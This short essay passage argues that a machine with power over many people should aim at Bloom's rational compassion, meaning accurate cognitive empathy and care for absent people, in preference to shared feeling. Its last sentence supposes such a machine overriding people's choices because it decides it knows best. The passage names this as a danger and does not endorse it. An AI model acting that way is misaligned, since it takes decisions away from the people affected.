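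For a machine with power over many people, Bloom's rational compassion therefore seems a better aim than shared feeling. The machine would need accurate cognitive empathy to know what people want, and it would have to care about those who were absent or unable to complain. It would also have to respect people's choices, because a machine that reasoned carefully about everyone's welfare could still decide it knew best.
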